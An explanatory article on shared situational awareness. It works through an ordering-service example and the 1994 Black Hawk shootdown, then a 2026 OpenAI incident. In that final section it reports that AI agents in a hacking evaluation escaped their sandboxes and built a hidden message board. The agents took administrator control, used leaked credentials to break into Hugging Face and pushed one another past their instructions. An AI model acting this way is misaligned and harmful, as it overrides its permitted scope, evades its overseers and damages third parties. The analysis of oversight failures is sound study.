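# Shared situational awareness when agents report through separate channels

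## What an overseer knows when agents report separately

Shared situational awareness is the degree to which team members have the same understanding of the facts they all need. The idea developed in military aviation and spread to command staffs, emergency services and teams that include AI systems. In any of these settings, several agents can report accurately to one overseer through separate channels, yet the overseer can still misunderstand the overall situation. A version of this problem contributed to a friendly fire incident in 1994, when American pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters while two controllers worked on different radio frequencies. Another arose in 2026, when separate teams at OpenAI held separate warnings about the company's agents.

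An *agent* here is a person, program or AI system that does part of a shared task and reports on it. The *overseer* is the person, team or program that receives the agents' reports and is responsible for the whole task. A *reporting channel* is any route by which information about an agent reaches the overseer, such as a radio frequency, a dashboard, an alert or a written summary. Channels are *unlinked* when no mechanism compares, orders or joins the information they carry.

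Suppose that a shop's ordering service breaks down on a Wednesday. One agent restores the database to Monday's backup and reports this by email. Another agent installs a new version of the ordering software and reports on a dashboard that the installation is complete. Both reports are true, but the overseer wrongly concludes from them that customers can order again. The new version needs data added to the database on Tuesday, which Monday's backup doesn't contain.

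The *overseer's picture* is what the overseer believes after combining the reports, in this case that the service works. The *actual state* is the condition of the database and the software, regardless of what anyone reports. A *divergence* is a difference between the two that matters for a decision. If the overseer thinks the restoration took eleven minutes and it took fourteen, the picture is wrong, but this is not a divergence because no decision depends on the difference. A mistaken belief that the service works is a divergence if the overseer relies on it to announce that the shop is open. Where the overseer is a program, "believes" means only that the program acts as if the statement were true.

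### Seeing the same facts and understanding them

The researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition of situational awareness in 1988, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on people working alongside AI systems, still builds on it. Endsley's definition has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant things in one's surroundings and what state they are in.
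2. Comprehension: understanding what those things mean together, given one's goals.
3. Projection: anticipating how they will stand in the near future.

The overseer of the ordering service perceives two facts correctly but fails at comprehension, because they don't realize that together the facts mean the service is broken. Projection then fails too, and the overseer expects orders to come in. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) make the general point in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* that an error at one level can contribute to errors at the others.

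Nofi (2000), in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, reports that the psychologist Barry McGuinness describes the levels as interlocking cycles rather than a sequence, because nobody enters a situation without expectations. An overseer who already expects the service to come back will look for a green mark on the dashboard, and may never open the page that lists what the new version requires.

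The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situational awareness predicted performance. That count leaves out studies that looked for the link and did not find it, so it is better evidence that awareness matters than of how much.

The committee uses two measures of a team's awareness, which are easy to confuse. Team awareness is high when every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. If a member lacks a fact he or she needs, it does not help that others know it. Shared awareness is high when members have the same understanding of the facts that several of them need. Telling members facts they don't need raises neither measure. For example, the restoring agent doesn't need to know the layout of the order form, but the overseer does need to know that the new version needs Tuesday's data.

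An obvious remedy is a *common operational picture*, a single display of the relevant facts that is identical for everyone who uses it. JESIP's *Common operating picture* (2022), part of the joint doctrine of Britain's emergency services, describes an overview that responders build by assessing and fusing information from several sources. The overview is meant to cover what has happened, what it implies, and what might happen next. These questions are close to Endsley's levels, so the doctrine asks for more than a map with symbols on it. *Building Situational Awareness in Joint and Combined Operations*, a text on American military command systems, describes something more modest. Commanders draw on common databases and can call up the same view when they need to, and it is hoped that they will also interpret it in the same way.

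A shared display does not ensure that everyone understands it the same way. Suppose an overseer and two agents see the same accurate display for the ordering service, with the lines "Database: Monday backup" and "Software: version 5". The agent that installed the software sees a fault at once, because it knows what version 5 requires. The agent that restored the database sees that its own job is finished, and the overseer sees two completed tasks.

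In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) apply the point to teams of people and autonomous systems. People and systems may interpret the same information differently, so sharing awareness takes more than sharing information. The paper also argues for a much stronger claim, that such systems cannot share awareness with people, partly because the systems cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. The argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment. The weaker claim is enough to explain the overseer's mistake, and it also applies to two people.

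Nofi notes the same ambiguity in the phrase "shared situational awareness". Some writers use it to mean awareness of a shared situation, where people know they are in something together. Others use it to mean shared awareness of a situation, where people understand it in the same way. Both agents may know they are repairing the same service and still understand the situation differently.

Being near the centre of a team doesn't guarantee a common understanding either. Saner and colleagues studied 17 people over five simulated rescues in a military training course on recovering missing personnel. They expected people with close links to the central coordinating team to share more awareness, but shared awareness was better further from that team. One exercise with 17 people can't establish a rule, but the result counts against assuming that the person who receives everyone's information will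 understand it as the others do.

### Five sources of divergence

In the example so far, the problem is that nobody passes on the fact that version 5 needs Tuesday's data. The installing agent knows this but has no particular reason to mention it, since nobody has told it that the database was restored to Monday's state. The restoring agent doesn't know which version is coming. Each agent's omission is reasonable given what it knows, so asking agents to be more conscientious would not help much. The National Academies describe a similar obstacle in military operations that combine several branches, where people must integrate data from "stove-piped" systems that share little data with one another.

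If the events happen in a different order, the trouble can come from an out-of-date report. At nine o'clock the database holds Tuesday's data, version 5 runs on it, and the dashboard correctly shows a working service. At ten the restoring agent puts the database back to Monday's data, but its email doesn't arrive until noon, and the dashboard refreshes only once a day. An overseer who checks the dashboard at eleven sees the service as it was at nine, before the restore.

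Even when both crucial facts arrive promptly, the names used in the reports can mislead the overseer. Suppose the restoring agent writes that "orders-db" is back to Monday's backup, and the dashboard shows that version 5 needs Tuesday's data in "primary store". Both names refer to the same database, but the overseer takes them for two and sees no conflict. The opposite mistake can happen when agents use one name for two things. Suppose both agents write "the database", and one reports that the database holds Tuesday's data. That agent means a copy that programmers use for testing, while the live database, which the software reads, still holds Monday's. The overseer wrongly concludes that version 5 has the data it needs.

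*Reports made at incompatible moments* are harder to spot, because every report may be fresh and every name clear:

- At 9:00 an agent reports that the database holds Tuesday's data. The old software is still running.
- At 9:05 the database goes back to Monday's backup.
- At 9:10 another agent installs version 5 and reports that it has done so.

At 9:11 the overseer combines the two reports and concludes that version 5 is running on Tuesday's data. That would be a working service, but it did not exist at any point that morning. An out-of-date report describes a state that was once real, whereas reports from incompatible moments can combine to describe one that never existed. Faster reporting makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out as long as something can change between one report and the next.

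The remaining source is a set of *reports that cannot all be true together*, and the conflict may appear only when three or more are combined. For example, one agent reports that the database holds nothing later than Monday, another that version 5 starts only if it finds Tuesday's data, and a third that version 5 has started. Any two of these reports could be true, but not all three, so an overseer who accepts them all must be wrong about something. This assumes that the agents are describing the same database at the same moment. If they are not, every report may be true, and the apparent conflict comes from confused names or mismatched times.

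A *false report* can mislead the overseer even when there is only one agent and one channel. For example, the restoring agent might write that the database holds Tuesday's data when it holds Monday's. Checking the statement against the database exposes the error. The same check helps much less with an unmentioned requirement, a stale dashboard, a confusion of names or a mismatch of moments, because in those cases each report was true of what its author meant at the time of writing. If several reports cannot all be true, at least one is false. The overseer can discover this by comparing them, without looking at the database, though the comparison alone won't show which report to reject.

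Having too much to read is a separate problem from missing a crucial fact. Suppose the email about Monday's backup and the notice about Tuesday's data both arrive on time and with matching names, but among four hundred other messages. The overseer has all the necessary information but not enough attention to find it. Fewer, better-sorted messages would help here, but they would make things worse if the crucial fact were already missing. Solving one problem can also cause the other. The National Academies recommend fitting each display to its user's role to reduce overload, but a filter that hides each software version's technical requirements from the overseer would remove the fact this case depends on. The committee also suggests displays that let users switch other roles' information on and off, which partly reduces this danger, though users still have to know when to switch it on.

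### Disagreement and divergence

Disagreement is a conflict between reports, or between what two people believe, and an overseer can find it by comparing channels. Divergence is a mismatch between the overseer's picture and the actual state, so finding it requires some access to that state.

Disagreement between channels is informative because there is only one actual state. If one agent reports by email that the live database held Monday's data, and another reports on the dashboard that it held Tuesday's data at the same moment, at least one report is wrong. An overseer who relied on either report now has a reason to check again. The disagreement doesn't prove that the overseer made a mistake that matters, since they may have believed the correct report all along, or the agents may differ over something that affects no decision.

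Agreement between separate reports is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. Saner and colleagues use a list of five possible outcomes, taken from earlier work by Jones and Endsley, for when two people answer the same question about a situation: both are right, only A is right, only B is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. Comparing the answers reveals every case in which they differ, but it can't distinguish two correct answers from two identical errors.

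Their worked example shows how this plays out over several facts. Seven facts, X1 to X7, make up the truth. One person reports X1, X3, X4, X6 and X7, together with two falsehoods, X8 and X9. The other reports X1, X2, X4 and X6, together with the falsehood X8. Consider an overseer who receives both accounts:

| What the overseer does | True facts in the picture | False facts in the picture |
|---|---|---|
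| Accepts everything that either person reports | X1, X2, X3, X4, X6, X7 | X8, X9 |
| Accepts only what both people report | X1, X4, X6 | X8 |

Accepting only the claims that both agents report removes one false claim but also three true ones, and a quarter of the accepted claims are false with or without this rule. The false claim X8 remains and now seems corroborated, because both agents report it. Neither agent reports X5, so comparing their accounts can't reveal that it is missing. This example is invented, and other numbers would make requiring agreement look better, but with any numbers the comparison would miss errors and gaps that both accounts share.

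How much an overseer should trust matching reports depends on whether the channels can fail independently. Suppose each agent misreports whether the database holds Tuesday's data one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so matching reports are wrong in about one case in 82. Now suppose both agents copy the date from the label on the backup file, and the label is wrong one time in ten. The reports then always match and are wrong one time in ten, so the second report adds no information. When the reports agree, the overseer can't tell from them which of these two situations applies.

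Researchers can avoid this problem in an exercise, because the instructor running the simulation knows what is happening in it. Saner and colleagues compared participants' answers with that "ground truth" and counted awareness as shared only if it was also accurate. Jones and Endsley count a common error as shared awareness, though inaccurate. The stricter rule prevents a team from scoring well when its members make the same mistake. Outside an exercise, an overseer has no instructor to ask and has to test the service directly, for instance by placing an order.

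Whether an overseer looks for more information depends on how confident they feel. Nofi reproduces a grid by McGuinness that compares what operators know with how sure they feel. Operators who feel unsure look for information, whether or not they lack any. Those in the worst position have lost some of the relevant information and don't realise it, so nothing prompts them to search. An overseer is in that position when two reports match because both rely on the same faulty label.

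## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: two controllers on two radio frequencies

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The same AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks other aircraft and directs them by radio, controlled both flights. But the helicopters spoke to one controller on board and the fighters to another, on a different frequency. The AWACS crew, the overseer in this case, had true reports that the helicopters had set off and that there were unknown aircraft at the place they had reached, but it didn't connect the two.

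The aircraft were part of Operation Provide Comfort, in which a coalition of 13 countries protected Kurds in northern Iraq after the Gulf War. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and each day its fighters searched the zone before its other aircraft entered. The Black Hawks were officially exempt from this rule because they flew so often to the Army's forward headquarters in Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption.

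GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the roles aboard the AWACS. An en route controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. Both worked under a senior director. The Airborne Command Element (ACE), an officer on the same aircraft, could order fighters to break off an attack.

### What each crew reported and what the screens showed

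Besides radar, the crews relied on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which one aircraft sends a radio query and the other's transponder answers with a code. The times below are local and approximate.

| Time | Helicopters, on the en route frequency | Fighters, on the zone frequency | AWACS screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:21 | Report entering the zone, then land at Zakhu | Not yet in the air | A track with a friendly helicopter symbol, which fades on landing |
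| 9:54 | Report leaving Zakhu for "Lima" | On their way to the zone | The en route controller restarts the track |
| 10:12 | Fly into mountains | On their way to the zone | The helicopters' radar and IFF returns fade |
| 10:20 | – | Report entering the zone | A minute later, the crew removes the helicopter symbol |
| 10:22 | – | Report an unknown aircraft, low and slow | Nothing at that position, as the controller tells the fighters |
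| 10:25 | – | Report it again | A return at that position. The controller confirms it but doesn't mention friendly helicopters |
| 10:28 | – | Lead pilot reports two "Hinds", Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew, and announces an attack | Fighters and helicopters too close together to tell apart |
| 10:30 | – | Both fighters fire | – |

"Lima" was the code name for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone. The en route controller didn't know this and didn't look it up, and he assumed the helicopters would stay near the boundary as they usually did. After the accident he looked for the list of code names and found it in another section of the aircraft. The helicopters' report was accurate and on time, but he didn't understand it because he didn't recognize the name.

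The AWACS lost sight of the helicopters because they flew low, behind mountains. For a while the computer kept moving their symbol at the last known speed and direction. A surveillance officer noticed the stray symbol and sent an arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about it. The director didn't respond, and the arrow vanished automatically after 60 seconds.

At his court-martial, the senior director gave two reasons for dropping the symbol. With no signal, the crew assumed that the helicopters had landed. The AWACS was also relaying its display to commanders on the ground, and the crew didn't want to show helicopters where they might not be. The second reason is reasonable, but removing the symbol was worse than leaving it in what might have been the wrong place, because it was the only visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. An empty patch of screen could now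 mean either that no helicopter was there or that nobody knew where the helicopter was.

According to GAO, a replay of the AWACS's tape shows the helicopters' IFF returns reappearing about seven minutes before the shootdown. The returns grew more frequent for three minutes and were continuous for the next two. In the last two minutes, the aircraft were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. So for about five minutes the crew had access to friendly IFF returns from the area where the fighters were reporting unknown aircraft. The president of the Air Force's accident board found no evidence that any of the controllers or their supervisors recognised this.

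The accounts differ on who answered the fighters' second report. Leveson and colleagues say it was the en route controller, while GAO describes the conversation about the intercept as one between the pilots and the zone controller. If the en route controller answered, one man had heard from both flights, and the failure had less to do with the separate channels than with how he interpreted what he heard.

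### What each separation hid

Because the helicopters stayed on the en route frequency, their crews couldn't hear the fighters report them as unknown and then as Hinds. Changing frequency alone would not have fixed this, because the F-15s had new anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks lacked. The fighter pilots would also have had to switch off the anti-jamming mode. Their instructions required this for several other types of aircraft with older radios, but did not list Black Hawks. The task force's commander later testified that staff had described the helicopters' use of the en route frequency to him as a safety measure, because of the older radios. With a common frequency and compatible radios, the helicopter crews might have recognised their own position in the fighters' calls and spoken up, provided the mountains didn't block the signal.

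Because the work was split between two controllers, the one guiding the fighters was unaware of the helicopters. Aircraft entering the zone were supposed to pass from the en route controller to the zone controller, but AWACS crews normally left helicopters with the en route controller, and this crew did too. Repairing this link would most likely have prevented the shootdown. Either controller, or the senior director above them, could have told the fighters that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu, were heading east and had not reported landing. They needed no new equipment to do this. They also didn't need the helicopters' exact position, because the fighters had already given the position of the aircraft they were asking about.

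The mismatch in identification codes probably mattered less than the accident board thought. IFF has several modes, each with its own codes. In Mode I, the helicopters were sending 42, the code for flights outside the zone, while the fighters were looking for 52, the code for flights inside it. The board's president concluded that this was why the fighters got no Mode I response. GAO disagreed, accepting an Air Force analysis that the fighters' equipment, at the settings the pilots said they had used on some attempts, should have shown any Mode I or Mode II response, whatever the code. The helicopters' Mode II codes were also correct, and the AWACS was receiving both modes. If something else was blocking the responses to the fighters, the right Mode I code might have made no difference.

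Neither the board nor GAO could explain why the lead pilot saw a friendly response on the secure Mode IV for about a second and then none. Leveson and colleagues describe the Air Force analysis as being about Mode IV, but GAO's text applies it to Modes I and II.

The Army and the Air Force scheduled their flights separately, so the F-15 pilots took off believing that no friendly helicopters would be in the zone. The Air Force's daily order listed the Black Hawks' flying times only "as required", because Army missions changed with the day's needs. The Army's daily updates came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for getting them to the Air Force staff who wrote it. Flight times on the order would have given the pilots a reason to doubt that a slow, low contact was Iraqi. But those times would not have identified the particular helicopters in front of them, and could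 have been wrong if plans changed that day.

The AWACS controllers had linked screens, and the crew was also sending the picture to the ground, but a common display was not enough on its own. Removing the helicopters' symbol at 10:21 took them out of the picture for everyone who used it. Their IFF returns reappeared on the controllers' screens a few minutes later, but the controllers still didn't warn the fighters.

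Calling the ACE might not have helped either. The pilots failed in their duty to report an intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him, but he was already listening. He testified that he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and that the speed of the attack surprised him. A direct call might have slowed the pilots down, but it would have exposed the mistake only if he or someone near him had then thought of the Black Hawks. GAO found it difficult to predict whether a call would have changed the outcome.

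### Individual error, drift or missing feedback

In May 1994, the accident board's president gave the Air Force's first official account of the shootdown in an opinion that GAO reprints. The opinion described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's command, continued with poor coordination of helicopter flights and inconsistent training, and ended with the misidentification. In September, an Air Force task force gave a narrower account, naming two breakdowns in the performance of individual crews: the AWACS crew had failed to give the fighters an accurate picture, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified their target.

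Many facts support the narrower account. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and his wingman looked for two or three. When the lead asked for confirmation that they were Hinds, the wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an ACE's order to break off another intercept, and the director of air operations had then told their representative that the ACE's word was final. The pilots also had no need to hurry. The mission director on the ground told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone.

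But careless pilots and an inattentive crew don't explain why the pilots expected no friendly helicopters, or why other Black Hawk crews also used the outside code inside the zone without anyone correcting them. The pilots' training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks that made these ones look like armed Hinds. Blaming a few people doesn't explain most of the separate mistakes, which an official who knew the investigations put at more than 130.

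Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) is the best-known attempt to explain how such mistakes become normal. Snook's term *practical drift* means that local practice gradually moves away from written procedure. A shortcut makes sense to the people who take it and usually causes no harm, so it becomes routine. It becomes dangerous when circumstances change or when someone else relies on the written rule.

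The missing handoff fits this well. Helicopters normally spent little time in the zone and stayed near its edge, so transferring them twice was extra work for no visible benefit. Leveson and colleagues infer, without crew testimony, that AWACS crews probably stopped doing it for this reason. The shortcut was harmless until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. According to Leveson and colleagues, Snook blamed the missed handoff on a broken computer terminal that made it harder for the two controllers to talk. They respond that en route controllers kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat in their usual places, side by side. If so, the missed handoff supports Snook's general idea better than his explanation of that morning.

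However, drift is a departure from a procedure, and in several places no procedure existed. Nobody had written rules for how AWACS crews should handle helicopters in the zone. The radio instructions omitted the Black Hawks. After the operation's mission changed in 1991, the task force abolished the post that coordinated the Army's flights with the Air Force's, without replacing it. Drift also doesn't explain why pilots ignored the earlier order to break off an intercept, since they were resisting a rule that their superiors were actively enforcing.

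Leveson and colleagues describe the operation as a hierarchy of controllers, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the pilots. For each level they name a *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold there to rule out the accident. At the lowest level, nobody may fire at a friendly aircraft. One level up, the fighter pilots must know who else is in the zone. They then examine why the controls failed to maintain each condition. The instructions may have been wrong or missing, two controllers may each have thought the other was responsible, or a controller may have misunderstood what was happening below them, often because they lacked feedback.

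The task force's commander is the clearest example. The Army's and the Air Force's chains of command met only at his level, so he was responsible for coordinating them. He also flew F-16s, and because he saw the Black Hawks' flight times at F-16 briefings, he assumed that every squadron received them. Only the F-16 squadron had arranged to get them. Its leader had made a special effort because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron's leader hadn't, because his pilots didn't fly low missions. No audit existed that would have shown the commander that other squadrons lacked the times. He had also ridden as a passenger on the Black Hawks and come away believing that the AWACS monitored them well.

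This explains the schedules and the commander's confidence better than the other accounts do. But "missing feedback" doesn't describe everything that went wrong, because some warnings did get through. In October 1993 helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and argued that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters, but nobody with the power to act did so. The commander also saw a problem with the supervision of F-15 pilots and asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but a superior refused.

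These cases can be classified as wrong control decisions in the framework of Leveson and colleagues. The framework has a category for almost every kind of mistake, which makes it a good checklist for investigators but also means that a single accident can hardly count against it. Leveson and colleagues chose this accident to evaluate Leveson's own model, which is another reason for some caution. I still think the framework explains why nobody combined the reports better than individual error does. Individual error better explains why the last safeguard, a look out of the cockpit, also failed.

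All three accounts rely on weak evidence about what the crews believed. Much of that evidence comes from people who faced possible prosecution when they testified, and the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape.

### What changed afterwards

The task force and its parent command began making changes the next day. GAO lists several that bear directly on the separations:

- Black Hawk flight times went onto the daily order.
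- The helicopters got radios that could reach the fighters.
- Every aircraft had to confirm by voice that its Mode IV worked before it entered the zone.
- Commanders defined the AWACS crews' duties more clearly.

Other measures addressed the final misidentification. Army helicopters got white stripes on their rotor blades, and new rules restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters. An F-15 pilot joined the staff. All AWACS crews had to requalify and had done so by October 1994. The number of crews rose from 28 to 40 by August 1996.

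A court-martial tried only the senior director and acquitted him. The Air Force later barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years and three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

GAO records what the military changed but doesn't measure how well the changes worked. A period without accidents afterwards wouldn't be enough to show that they did, because the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before the shootdown, with most of these gaps already in place. When a second assessment team visited in October 1995, after eighteen months of corrections, it made another 166 recommendations.

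## OpenAI's agents in 2026: warnings held by different teams

The AWACS crew had about eight minutes between the fighters' first report of an unknown aircraft and the shots, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about six weeks between the first warning and its agents' break-in at another company. In late May 2026, some of its staff noticed an AI agent using a message board that nobody had intended the agents to have. Staff came across the agents' activity again on 27 June and 5 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents using a new version of the board broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

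The main source on who noticed what is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, so the company is describing its own mistakes. The report doesn't name the teams involved or explain how they were supposed to share information.

### How isolated agents came to share a message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability, so it switched off some of the usual safeguards. It relied instead on *sandboxes*, closed computer environments meant to keep each agent away from the internet and the other agents.

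The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a store of software packages that it ran on its own servers. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day, and over time they added their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

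The research model behind most of the later attack was in training while agents had this board and internet access. OpenAI afterwards found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced the model. The sighting in late May was therefore a warning about both a hole in the network and what a model was learning.

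ExploitGym gave the agents a reason to look for help, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up on them. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the July board.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

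### Who knew what

| Date | Who | What they knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call responders at OpenAI | Investigated an alert about scanning inside the research network. Linked it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. Advised that the run need not stop |
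| 5 July | Leaders of OpenAI's response to the outage | Their responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in to Artifactory. The board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had suffered an intrusion, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
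| 19 July | Security responders at OpenAI | Investigated an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory and linked it to ExploitGym. Saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies | Found the same credentials, the same OpenAI hostname and the same outside account in their two investigations |

By 17 July, each company had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face was investigating an attack by an unknown party. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI had already dealt with agents that broke out of their limits, but it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim itself. Its staff asked whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. That was a sensible question for a customer, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask where the attack came from.

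Matching details connected the two companies' findings. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials as part of its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These details served as shared identifiers, though nobody had created them for that purpose. One match could have been a coincidence, but together they made a shared cause very likely.

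The companies might have made the connection three days earlier if they had exchanged technical evidence during the customer enquiry. That depends on whether Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July. An earlier match could have stopped the agents before 19 July, when they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because that attack had ended on 13 July.

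### Unlinked or underestimated

The response on 5 July is the best evidence that the problem was that teams did not link their warnings. OpenAI's security staff found a compromised server, blocked the route that the agents had used to become administrators, removed the credential that the agents shared, and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The repair closed one way in but did not change the agents' behaviour. To decide whether it was safe to restart the tests, the leaders needed to know that the agents had been seeking each other out for weeks, which staff elsewhere in the company knew.

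The responders who took the alert on 27 June, however, already knew that the scanning came from an ExploitGym run, that the agents had improvised a message board, and that the agents were using the store to get at other systems. They still advised that the run could continue, so missing information from another team does not seem to explain the decision. In terms of Endsley's three levels, the responders succeeded at perception and at least partly at comprehension, but misjudged what was likely to happen next.

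OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so its agents would be expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking. But each agent had permission to attack only its assigned target, not the network around it. It's hard to judge from outside how alarming the alert looked at the time without knowing how many other alerts responders handled that month and how many proved harmless. The alerts that mattered stand out in hindsight, but they may not have stood out in June.

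The two explanations also affect each other. If the June responders had known about the sighting in late May, they would have seen that the board was at least a month old and that agents had already reached the internet, which might have changed their advice. But a shared record would also have contained that advice, so linking the warnings could have spread the mistaken judgement along with the facts. A leader who looked up the board on 5 July would have found that colleagues had examined it eight days earlier and seen no need to stop anything.

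Underestimation looks like the more basic failure, because people who had the main facts together let the run continue. But the missing link mattered more between 5 and 7 July, the last good opportunity to prevent the breach, when the leaders had stopped the tests and were deciding when to restart them. They didn't get the chance to decide with an understanding of the board, and nobody can know whether they would then have kept the tests stopped.

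The underestimation may be partly due to how OpenAI classified its problems. OpenAI's running summary, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, acknowledges that the company first understood the affair mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of *misalignment*, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developer didn't want. A security responder would treat an improvised message board as another misuse of a server and rebuild the server to fix it, while a researcher who studies how models behave would be more likely to expect the agents to build another board. Exchanging logs would not be enough, for the same reason that seeing "version 5" on the display didn't help the restoring agent in the ordering-service example.

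Outside accounts sometimes merge the separate warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the report as showing that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, gives only the second explanation, saying that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May "and let the evaluation run". According to OpenAI, the sighting happened in late May, but the advice to let a run continue came a month later, after a different alert. Joining the two creates a decision that appears nowhere in the report, much as an overseer can combine true reports from different moments into a state that never existed. It also makes OpenAI seem to have known more in May than the evidence supports.

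OpenAI's own wording varies too. It concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but writes "should" instead of "could" in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the post, it also blames weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early warnings. OpenAI in effect accepts both explanations, since failing to escalate a warning leaves it unlinked to others, and failing to respond suggests that someone underestimated it.

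### The agents' board and the responders' records

The fullest account of the agents' side is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

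More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. They asked each other questions, divided up the work and posted what they discovered. One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. Agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to help avoid interfering with each other's work. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found materials that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.

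OpenAI's staff had no comparable place to share what they discovered. The team in late May had its observation, the June responders had their investigation, and the July responders had a damaged server and a new security case. Staff could have read the board itself, which was on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI kept the old store's contents when it took the server offline on 5 July, so the record of the first board survived the rebuild, but the leaders didn't know that it was a conversation.

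The agents shared a lot of information through the board, but they were wrong about how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret answers that ExploitGym asks for. But after reading the published paper about the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so hundreds of them spent days investigating a check that didn't exist. Their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right, because the belief came from the same paper and spread through the same board.

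In the technical report, OpenAI emphasises a different motive, describing agents that went looking for solutions to their tasks. The blog post is closer to METR's account and adds that the effort didn't improve the agents' scores.

Agents also used the board to give orders, and nothing on it showed who had the authority to do so. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Other agents left after recognising that the group was attacking a real company, and one posted on the board that it would not take part. Coordination sometimes broke down, for example when agents ignored requests to pause work that was blocking others.

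### What METR could check

METR's investigation can't settle the dispute between the two explanations, because it didn't cover what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material METR reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. So METR neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's account of the late May sighting, the June advice or the July leaders.

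Three researchers did the work at OpenAI's offices in six days over three visits. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it did not want to deter companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

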